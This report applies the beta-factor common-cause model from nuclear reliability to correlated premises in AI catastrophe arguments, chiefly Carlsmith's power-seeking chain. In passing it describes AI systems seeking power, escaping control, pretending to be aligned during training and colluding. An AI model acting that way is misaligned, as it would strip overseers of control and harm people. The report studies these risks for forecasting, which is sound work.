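# Modelling shared causes in AI catastrophe arguments with beta-factor mixtures

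## Background: multiplying the premises of an AI risk argument

Many arguments that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe are premise chains, which are lists of claims that together imply the catastrophe. A typical chain has five or six premises, for instance that people will build very capable AI systems, that some of those systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that humans will fail to stop them. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, the author gives each premise a probability and multiplies them.

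The result is one version of what people in the field call p(doom). Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explained p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and added that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The same caution applies to every number in a chain, since each is a credence, or degree of belief, rather than a measured frequency.

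Even if everyone accepts the credences, multiplying them can give the wrong answer, because the right credence for one premise depends on what is assumed about the others.

### Two premises

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system with a hidden fault. The fault reaches the public only if the company's testers miss it (premise A) and an outside auditor misses it too (premise B). Say the testers miss 40% of such faults and the auditor misses 50%. These are unconditional probabilities, meaning each is the probability of one premise without assuming anything about the other.

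Multiplying them gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. This is the independent product, and it is right only if the two premises are independent, meaning that learning the truth of one leaves the probability of the other where it was. Here that seems unlikely. If the testers missed the fault, it is probably a subtle one, and a subtle fault is harder for the auditor as well. Let the auditor's chance of missing it, given that the testers did, be 80%. That is a conditional probability, written P(B | A), where the vertical bar means "given". The product rule, which holds whether or not the premises are independent, uses this number:

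P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

So the fault gets through 32% of the time, compared with 20% if the two checks were independent (own calculation, on invented figures). The auditor still misses 50% of faults overall, since missing 80% of the faults the testers missed and 30% of those they caught gives 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50. The two unconditional miss rates are compatible with any joint probability from 0, if the testers and the auditor never miss the same fault, to 40%, if the auditor misses everything the testers miss.

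For a longer chain the rule extends one premise at a time:

P(all n premises) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(n | all earlier premises)

An author who supplies these conditional probabilities can multiply them without assuming independence. The product can be wrong if the probabilities are unconditional, or if the author labels them conditional but estimated them without fully assuming that the earlier premises are true.

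### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out the most explicit chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them achieve those objectives. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

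He worries about misalignment, which he distinguishes from ordinary malfunction. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he illustrated the difference with employees. One who gives a bad presentation has failed through incompetence, while one who cleverly steals your money is competently pursuing the wrong objective. Power helps with most objectives, so a capable system with the wrong ones would have a reason to seek it.

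The table gives his premises in plain words, each with a 2070 deadline, and his credences from April 2021. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| | Premise | Given | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 21% |
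| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 1–3 | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to about 5%. As the "Given" column shows, he states every premise after the first as conditional on all the earlier ones, and his reasoning sometimes relies on those conditions. For premise 4, he writes that once he assumes premises 2 and 3, the probability of a high-impact failure "goes up a lot", because people are then likely to be building systems that are both misaligned and tempting to deploy. His 65% for premise 4 therefore applies only if the earlier premises hold. Without them, his number would presumably be a good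 deal lower, though he does not give one.

For premise 3, Carlsmith does give something close. In an appendix he shortens the argument to three premises, dropping the one about incentives, and his credence that aligned systems will be much harder to build falls from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. If the credence is 40% with strong incentives, and strong incentives are 80% likely, it must be about 15% without them to average 35% (own calculation). Multiplying 80% by 35%, as though the two premises were independent, would give 28% for the pair, while Carlsmith's conditional figures give 32%. The gap is small and the numbers are too rough to rely on it, but it shows dependence between two premises in an author's own credences.

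Restating the argument can drop the conditions on its premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reproduces the six premises as a leading formulation of the argument he criticises, and notes in a footnote that he treats them as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith does not. This does not affect his criticism, because he attacks the reasons behind premises 3 and 4 and does not multiply probabilities. But attaching Carlsmith's percentages to Thorstad's wording would cause a problem. If the six premises have unconditional probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95%, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere between 0 and 40% (own calculation). Assuming independence gives 5%.

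Carlsmith held these numbers loosely. His total ranged from roughly 1% to 40% under low and high settings for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised the overall figure to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new credences for the separate premises. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", which makes 65% by 2070 for premise 1 look dated. The six credences from 2021 are still useful as a worked example, because each has a precise statement and a published explanation, but they should not be read as anyone's current forecast.

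### A chain of escapes

The second worked case runs in the opposite direction. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, the AI will kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagreed in a long review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which lists five points at which humanity might escape and gives each a probability. The catastrophe happens only if every escape fails, so the premises of the chain are the failures, and each has a probability of one minus the chance of escape.

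| Stage | Way out | Chance of escape | Chance it fails | Product so far (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4 | A near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
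| 5 | Even a superintelligence could not kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The whole calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. This figure covers only misaligned AI; the blogger puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. Like Carlsmith, he means each number to be conditional on the other escapes having failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, rewrote the stages with these conditions spelled out, and the blogger accepted the paraphrase.

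The blogger also makes a more general argument in the review. If every stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is still only 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three. A footnote adds the case of someone who finds the whole subject too hard and puts 50% on every step, which gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. The arithmetic is correct for conditional probabilities, but someone who puts 50% on every step because the subject is hard is recording the same uncertainty five times rather than estimating five conditional probabilities.

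### One fact behind several premises

A commenter on the review made roughly this objection to the 90% example, expecting mistakes in the five predictions to be "significantly correlated" and asking why Bentham's Bulldog had combined them as if they were independent. The blogger could answer that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others, but one of his own revisions gives some reason to doubt that he conditioned far enough. He originally put the chance that a superintelligence could kill everyone (stage 5) at 70%, then raised it to 80% on learning that an advanced model might soon run on an ordinary PC instead of needing a data centre. A model that runs on a PC is also harder to shut down and ban, which bears on stage 4, but his note mentions no change to that estimate.

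The difficulty of alignment is the more important example. Suppose that giving an AI system the intended goals is very hard, for reasons nobody yet understands. Then ordinary training (the blogger's stage 2) probably fails, and so do the cleverer methods of stage 3. In Carlsmith's chain, the same fact makes premise 3 true almost by definition. It also makes premise 4 more likely, and probably premise 5 too, since people who cannot align their systems will have trouble repairing them after the first disasters. If alignment turns out to be easy, these premises tend to be false together. A shared condition is a fact like this, which nobody can observe yet and which shifts the probabilities of several premises in the same direction.

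Harms made this point about stages 2 and 3 in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Some of the blogger's reasons for optimism at stage 3, such as steering a system's drives through reinforcement learning, rely on methods already assumed to have failed at stage 2. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which leaves the chance of failure at 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The merger makes it easier to see that two moderate-sounding 70% chances amount to 91% confidence that some alignment method will work. That is a strong claim, and someone who would not make it directly has probably counted the same reason for optimism twice.

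How subtle a fault is can act as a shared condition that makes the testers and the auditor fail together. Suppose half of all faults are subtle and half are obvious. The testers miss 70% of the subtle ones and 10% of the obvious ones, and the auditor misses 90% and 10%. Averaged over both kinds, the testers miss 40% and the auditor 50%, as before. Suppose also that the two are independent once the kind of fault is fixed. Then 63% of subtle faults (0.70 × 0.90) and 1% of obvious ones (0.10 × 0.10) get past both, which averages to 32% of all faults (own calculation). This matches the figure that the conditional probability gave earlier, and almost all of it comes from the subtle faults. The independent product of 20% is wrong because it averages each premise over the two kinds of fault before multiplying.

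Carlsmith lists several biases that many-step arguments like his own invite. One is the difficulty of imagining what one would believe if the earlier premises were true, which may lead an author to treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Yudkowsky includes the same error in what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Neither point shows that a particular overall probability is too low. If the author conditioned properly, that probability already accounts for the correlation, and a further correction would count it twice.

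Reliability engineers met the same problem with backup systems, where a single flood can disable both a pump and its spare. One of their answers was the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into a shared part and an independent part. Applying that split to premises lets a reader calculate how much a given amount of sharing changes the total for a chain like either of these two, and judge whether the chain needs the correction.

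## How the beta-factor model splits a component's failures

A nuclear plant that needs one cooling pump may install three, so that cooling fails only if all three pumps do. But a single flood can disable all three, and so can a mechanic who reassembles each one wrongly. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

Zio's lecture slides *Dependent Failures* give an example in which multiplying the components' failure probabilities greatly understates the risk. Each component is down 20% of the time, and a designer wants enough of them in parallel that the chance of all being down together is below one in ten billion. By multiplication, fifteen are enough. But if all fifteen run off one power supply that is down with probability one in 100,000, the system fails with at least that probability, however many components the designer adds to the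 same supply. That probability is about 300,000 times the one that multiplication gives for fifteen components (own calculation).

An analyst who knows about the power supply can add it to the model as a separate item. The beta-factor model is meant for the remaining shared causes, which are too many or too obscure to list. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also excludes cascades, in which one component's failure makes the next one fail, from the term "common cause failure". Premises can be linked in this way too. In Carlsmith's chain, strong incentives (premise 2) raise the probability of premise 3 directly, without any hidden condition affecting both.

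### The square-root rule

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the regulator's first attempt to quantify common causes of failure. It founded probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure probabilities of a plant's parts. One appendix used bounds to quantify "common mode failures", then the term for much the same thing.

If two components tend to fail together, the chance that both fail is at least the product of their separate probabilities and at most the smaller of the two. The study used the geometric mean of these bounds, which is the square root of their product. For three components that each fail with probability 0.01, the bounds are one in a million and one in a hundred, and the rule gives one in 10,000. Zio remarks that the rule has no proven theoretical foundation. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton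 and colleagues, includes a short history of the subject that quotes Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, who at the time called the validity of the procedure "extremely weak".

The bounds are sound, but the rule uses only the components' separate failure probabilities, so it gives the same answer for three identical pumps in one basement as for three different pumps in three buildings.

This was one of many complaints about the study. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations, and recounts that the regulator partly rejected the study in 1979. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a historical post on the agency's blog, the Commission disavowed the executive summary, and a major reactor accident then restored the study's reputation. The study had identified weaknesses that led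 to that accident, at Three Mile Island. Engineers kept using risk assessment, but to handle common causes they turned to models with an explicit parameter for how much the components share.

### Fleming's split

The engineer Karl Fleming had already proposed such a model in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974), published a year before the final version of WASH-1400, although later accounts usually date the model to 1975. The NRC handbook, which Fleming co-wrote, describes the model as the first common-cause model that analysts used in applied risk studies.

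The model starts from a component's failure rate λ, the number of times it fails per unit of time, and splits it in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The part (1 − β)λ covers failures that affect this component alone, and the part βλ covers failures from a shared cause that disables the whole group. So β is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. Equivalently, Rausand defines β in *Common Cause Failures* as the probability that a failure is a common-cause failure, given that the component has failed. With β = 0.1, ninety of every hundred failures of a pump affect only that pump, and the other ten disable all the pumps in the group.

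The same split applies to Q, the probability that a component fails when it is needed:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

To get the probability that all n components fail, Vatn (2021), in *TPK4120*, treats the shared cause as one extra, imaginary component whose failure is enough to stop the system. There are then two ways to lose everything. The imaginary component fails with probability βQ. Or every real component fails for reasons of its own; each does so with probability (1 − β)Q, and since these failures are independent, the probability of all n together is ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

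P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The sum is approximate because it double-counts the cases where both things happen. If Q is small, those cases are rare enough to ignore.

### Three pumps

Suppose each pump fails on demand with probability Q = 0.01, and β = 0.1, a value that Zio gives for a first screening. If three pumps fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. In the beta-factor model, shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to this probability, and independent failures contribute 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total is about one in a thousand.

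The probability under the model is therefore about 1,000 times the independent product, a ratio called the uplift. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of pumps, alongside the square-root rule (own calculation).

| Pumps | If independent | Square-root rule | Beta-factor model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 925 |
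| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The square-root rule and Fleming's beta-factor model nearly agree for two pumps. They diverge for larger numbers, because each additional pump still cuts the risk tenfold under the rule, while in the beta-factor model pumps beyond the second barely reduce it further. With three pumps, the shared term already accounts for more than 99.9% of the total.

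A smaller β does help. Engineers try to lower it by putting the pumps in separate rooms, buying them from different makers or giving them to different maintenance crews. If that brings β down to 0.01, the three pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Even at β = 0.001, where only one pump failure in a thousand is shared, the probability that all three fail together is eleven times what it would be if they failed independently (own calculation). So when failures are rare, an analyst cannot dismiss a shared cause just because it explains very few of them.

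### Where the model goes wrong

The formula assumes that the components are identical, that failures are rare, and that a shared cause always fails the whole group. The last assumption is false for real equipment. Rausand points out that in a group of m components, the model allows a failure to affect either one component or all m, but records from nuclear plants include many partial failures, such as two pumps out of four. The NRC handbook nevertheless reports that in some cases the model is reasonably accurate, and only slightly too pessimistic, for up to three or four redundant components. For larger groups, it generally overstates the risk.

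An engineer can often accept an error in that direction because it leads to a safer plant, but it has no such benefit in an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The two chains in the previous section have five and six premises, just past the range where the model did well on hardware. The hardware result does not transfer directly to these chains, but the reason behind it still applies, because the more premises a chain has, the less plausible it is that one condition settles all of them.

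The model's shared term also stays the same regardless of how many components the system needs. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, shows the same shared term for a pair of safety channels of which one must work and a set of three of which two must work. If the plant needs two of its three pumps instead of one, system failure becomes about 300 times more likely under independence, but only 24% more likely in the beta-factor model, because the shared term of 0.001 makes up most of the failure probability in both cases (own calculation). This fault matters less for a premise chain, where the catastrophe follows only if every premise is true, just as a plant that needs one of its three pumps fails only if all three do.

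Another criticism is that reducing shared failures in the model raises the rate of independent ones. If better separation between pumps halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 while λ stays fixed, the independent part (1 − β)λ goes up, as if moving the pumps apart had made each one more likely to break down by itself. Rausand calls this behaviour strange and notes that analysts often forget to compensate for it. The C-factor model, an alternative, instead defines the shared rate as a fraction of the independent rate, so removing shared failures lowers the total.

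The fixed total is an advantage when the model is applied to premises, because revising an estimate of how much two premises have in common should not by itself change the unconditional probability of either.

Later models mostly relaxed the rule that a shared cause fails everything. In the binomial failure rate model of 1977, shocks hit the group at random and each component then fails with some probability p, independently of the others. With p = 1, this is the beta-factor model. (The testers and the auditor in the previous section behave this way. Given a subtle fault, each is likely to miss it, independently of the others.) The original version underestimated how often many components fail together, so analysts added "lethal" shocks that fail all of them. The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds a fraction for each further component. Its γ is the share of common-cause failures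 that reach at least a third component, so with γ = 0.5 the shared term for three pumps drops from 0.001 to 0.0005. The alpha-factor model, which O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model* dates to 1987, uses the fractions of all failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, which are easier to estimate from plant records. These models are more realistic but have more parameters, and each parameter needs data or a judgement to support it.

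### From pumps to premises

O'Connor and Mosleh, in *A General Cause Based Methodology*, say that the popular common-cause models apply only to identical redundant components, and premises are not identical. For components that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen describe replacing the separate failure rates with their geometric mean, which they consider adequate if the rates are of similar size. This does not work well for premises. If one premise has an unconditional probability of 40% and another has 95%, their geometric mean is 62%. With β = 1, the formula would make both true 62% of the time, although the first is true only 40% of the time (own calculation). Premises also depend on different things. The difficulty of alignment, which links several of Carlsmith's later premises, has little to do with whether APS systems become affordable.

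The approximate formula works for pumps because they rarely fail, but it becomes inaccurate for the premises in these arguments, which have probabilities like 40% or 80%. For two premises at 90% each and β = 0.1, it gives 0.09 + 0.81² ≈ 0.75, which is below the 0.9² = 0.81 expected if the premises were independent (own calculation). A shared cause that makes both premises true cannot make them less likely to be true together, so premises need an exact formula.

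Shared causes also raise the joint probability by a much smaller factor when the individual probabilities are large. If three pumps each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that all three fail together is at most 0.01, which is 10,000 times the independent product. For three premises at 50% each, the independent product is 12.5% and the ceiling is 50%, so shared causes can raise the total at most fourfold (own calculation). The thousandfold uplift for the pumps depends on their reliability, so we shouldn't expect a similar uplift for a chain of moderately likely premises.

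Pumps and premises also differ when the shared cause is absent. Without it, a pump's failure probability falls only from 1% to about 0.9%. But easy alignment would make several premises much less likely at once, so a model for premises has to represent worlds in which they are false together as well as worlds in which they are true together.

Finally, pumps have failure records from which β can be estimated, while premises have no such records. For a pair of pumps that technicians always test together, the NRC handbook's simple estimate of β is the number of component failures that came in pairs divided by the number of all component failures. If the log has 90 single failures and 5 double ones, then 10 of the 100 component failures came in pairs, and the estimate is 0.1 (own calculation, on invented figures). The estimate still involves judgement, because common-cause events are scarce,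 analysts have to decide which failures really had a shared cause, and they often borrow the ratio from other plants on the assumption that it carries over.

For premises about AI, β has to express how much of a person's uncertainty about one premise is shared with their uncertainty about the next. It cannot be a frequency, because each premise is a claim about one future, and we have no record of many civilisations building advanced AI from which to count how often premises came true together. The difficulty of alignment may also already be a settled fact, unlike a flood, which strikes some plants and spares others.

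## Identifying a condition that several premises share

Before assigning a number to the shared part of a premise chain, an author has to say what the premises share. The author should be able to name a fact about the world that, once learned, would move the probabilities of at least two premises in the same direction, and say which premises it would not affect.

The shared condition has to be a fact that someone could learn without first learning whether the premises are true. The subtlety of the hidden fault in the earlier example qualifies, because an engineer could study the fault and find it subtle before the testers or the auditor had looked for it. "The future goes badly" does not qualify, because it changes the probability of every premise only by restating the conclusion. An analyst can catch most candidates of this kind by asking which premises keep the same probability, since a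 real condition is usually irrelevant to some premises in the chain.

### Four conditions in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith often uses the same few facts to support different premises, though he does not list them as shared conditions. The table shows four such conditions, each worded so that it makes catastrophe more likely if true. "Yes" means that the condition clearly makes the premise more likely on his reasoning, and "weakly" means that the link is indirect or small. The marks are an interpretation of his report, not his own classification.

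| Condition | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard | – | – | yes | yes | yes | weakly |
| Capabilities rise fast | yes | – | weakly | yes | yes | – |
| Competition is strong | weakly | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Institutions respond badly | – | – | weakly | yes | yes | – |

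The difficulty of alignment is almost the same as premise 3, so it needs a separate definition. Premise 3 is either true or false, whereas difficulty comes in degrees. Even if premise 3 is true, alignment might be anywhere from just out of reach to hopeless, and how hard it is still matters for premises 4 and 5.

Carlsmith mentions alignment difficulty when he discusses how many developers will be able to build APS systems. More developers means more chances that one is careless, but he notes that their systems can turn out safe or unsafe together even without coordination, and he names the ease of alignment as "one source of correlation". Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if a single fact determines all ten outcomes (own calculation, on invented figures). Correlation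 between developers therefore lowers the risk that at least one fails, unlike correlation between premises, which raises the probability that all of them are true. The passage supports treating alignment difficulty as a shared condition, but it does not show how much this condition raises the total probability.

His discussion of correction is more directly relevant to the premises. He writes that to stop dangerous failures from recurring, people will probably have to address at least one of their causes, such as the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy or the number of developers. So whatever made premise 4 true is likely to still be in place while people are trying to prevent premise 5 from coming true.

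Hard alignment might also affect premise 6, because Carlsmith allows that AI systems that took power could be partly aligned and so produce a less terrible future. This has little effect on the arithmetic, because his credence in premise 6 is already 95% and no condition could multiply it by more than about 1.05 (own calculation).

The speed of AI progress covers both how early APS systems arrive and how steeply capabilities rise after that. The first affects premise 1 and the time left for alignment research before 2070, and the second affects premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting premise 4 include "warning shots", his term for early misbehaviour in weaker systems that people notice and correct. A steep rise leaves little time between those warnings and much more dangerous systems. It also weakens later correction, because laws and safety practices have less time to adapt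 and a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage to whoever holds it, including a misaligned AI. Carlsmith thinks a steep rise makes catastrophe more likely but isn't required for it.

Competition affects earlier premises in the chain. It strengthens the incentives in premise 2 and makes a doubtful system more attractive to deploy, which is part of premise 3. A developer may cut safety work to keep its position, and its rivals may then cut theirs. Competition also affects correction, because safer methods may cost more or perform worse, which puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, including those trying to use aligned systems for defence. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. He points out that drug companies also gain from being first to market but do not necessarily race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

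How well institutions respond matters mostly for premises 4 and 5. After a serious failure, governments might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. Carlsmith cites nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that societies have held back. Climate change is his counterexample. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet the problem continues to grow.

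A government that failed to prevent the first disasters may also be poor at containing them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Their framework analyses prevention separately from recovery, but they warn that this does not make the causes independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. They also define a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to govern them. An author could use that gap as a single condition combining fast progress with weak institutions, though Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure.

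All four conditions affect premises 4 and 5, and all have at least some effect on premise 3. Fewer of them affect premises 1, 2 and 6, which limits how much a shared condition can raise the combined probability. The 40% ceiling given earlier for Carlsmith's percentages, read as unconditional, assumes that all six premises can move together. If only premises 3 to 5 do, and the other three are independent, the ceiling falls to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 20% (own calculation). Applying one shared fraction to the whole chain, without checking which premises the condition affects, can therefore overstate the correction.

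### Safeguards that fail together

Premises 3 to 5 are partly claims about safeguards. They are more likely to be true if training fails to produce aligned systems, if tests fail to catch dangerous systems and if later attempts to repair those systems fail. These safeguards may share weaknesses that would make all three premises more likely to be true.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such weaknesses in alignment techniques. The conference version (Dung and Mai, 2026) appeared in the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026. Dung and Mai start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking imperfect protections in the hope that at least one holds. As with the backup pumps, extra layers add little if they share a cause of failure.

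Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Three of them fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- In RLAIF, an AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

The other four depart further from current practice or work on the model's internals:

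- In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains the combined skill back into them.
- Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

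Dung and Mai then assessed these seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They used each technique's design and the existing literature to judge the 49 combinations. RLHF, for example, is vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people cannot accurately rate work they no longer understand. It is not vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, because the ratings come directly from people. The table shows the results, except those they marked as unclear.

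| Failure mode | Techniques affected |
|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | 6: all except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4: RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4: RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Further training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4: RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
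| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4: RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | 3: RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers cannot or will not pay the technique's extra cost | 2: Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared weakness. A model might learn to be honest in situations like those in its training but behave differently elsewhere. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have almost identical weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to their common training process. Scientist AI differs most from the rest, since it does not depend on alignment training and its only definite weakness in the table is cost. Some entries are debatable, because Dung and Mai's discussion also counts extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI and acknowledges that iterated amplification may be open to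 deception and collusion.

The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and theoretical, and it reports no experiments. It also gives no probabilities, so "six of seven" can't be converted into a value of β. The number of techniques vulnerable to dangerous generalisation matters little if such generalisation is very unlikely. The paper still gives good reason not to multiply the failure probabilities of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation as if they were independent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the same rule to safeguards in general. When the dependence between two safeguards is unknown, it gives only the lowest and highest possible probability that both fail.

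A shared weakness in training can connect premises that seem to concern different stages. Suppose alignment training generalises dangerously. Developers then find it hard to build systems that stay aligned outside training, which supports premise 3. Systems that passed their tests misbehave once deployed, which supports premise 4. Defenders may use other AI systems to detect and contain the damage, but those systems may also fail if developers trained them in the same way, which supports premise 5.

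Strong competition could make this overlap worse. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer of the common weaknesses but cost more, and Dung and Mai expect private companies to be reluctant to pay for them for fear of falling behind. Those companies would then rely on the cheaper techniques, which tend to fail under the same conditions.

### One shared fraction or an explicit network

If an author can name a shared condition, including it in the model as a variable seems better than compressing it into a single β. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for each of its risk scenarios, partly to make the dependencies clear.

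Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, support part of this objection. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they report that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, an assumption they call "rarely justified". But they also explain why modellers make it. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate, and ten parameters have 45. Bayesian networks avoid listing every pair, but their probability tables can grow exponentially as variables gain causes. Experts also struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers, and a standard network cannot represent feedback loops.

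Drawing the diagram does not by itself solve the problem. An interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling program Analytica, lets users set the six probabilities with sliders and compare them with estimates from reviewers of his report. It can also replace each probability with a distribution, to represent uncertainty about the estimate itself. With Carlsmith's figures, widening the distributions lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. This is because the model treats the six estimates as independent, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. For two estimates x and y, the general rule is:

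mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be high together, as they would if both depended on how hard alignment is. The model's builders think the true covariances are probably not zero, but they did not include any, even though their model has roughly 150 objects and is far more elaborate than Carlsmith's multiplication.

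A more fundamental criticism is that one cause can affect several premises, but Carlsmith's chain follows a single path, as if each premise had one cause and one effect. The product rule still holds, but shared causes make its conditional probabilities harder to estimate. To estimate premise 5, an author has to imagine all the worlds in which premises 1 to 4 are true. In some, alignment is nearly solved and defenders have aligned systems, while in others nobody has any. The author then has to take a weighted average over these worlds, and readers can't see the worlds or the weights from the single percentage that results.

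The specialist in inference who made this criticism built a Bayesian network of eleven propositions as an alternative. Three of them are that an AI has misaligned goals, that it escapes human control and that it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Each can be true only if a workable design for advanced AI exists, which has a 65% probability by 2070. At the network's central settings, the three propositions have unconditional probabilities of about 44%, 44% and 13%. Their product is 2.5%, but the network's probability that all three are true is 6.1%, almost entirely because they need the same design (own calculation).

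This extra detail requires more estimates. The network has five starting probabilities and 68 conditional ones. Most of the conditional probabilities must logically be zero, but about 30 numbers in total still require judgement (own count), including 16 about incentives that the specialist calls speculative. The overall estimate is 1.7% by 2070, lower than Carlsmith's 5%, partly because people who can see the danger have less incentive to build the system. This is an example of one fact making some premises more likely and others less likely.

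The smallest network with a shared condition is a two-state model. It has one unobserved condition, which either holds or does not, and arrows from that condition to the premises. Given the condition's state, the premises are independent. For six premises, the model needs 13 numbers: the probability of the condition and two probabilities for each premise. A premise that the condition does not affect needs only one probability, so if the condition affects only premises 3 to 5, the model needs ten numbers (own calculation). A single β is simpler because it adds only one number to the original six, but it applies the same shared fraction to every premise. It is useful for quickly checking whether dependence could matter. If it could, and the author can name the condition, the two-state model is the better choice.

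A model with two states, "easy" and "hard", needs a third when the cases in between behave differently from both. If alignment is moderately hard, so that serious failures occur but developers can fix them afterwards, premise 4 is likely and premise 5 is not. Without a third state, the model must group these worlds with the easy ones, which understates the probability of premise 4, or with the hard ones, which overstates the probability of premise 5.

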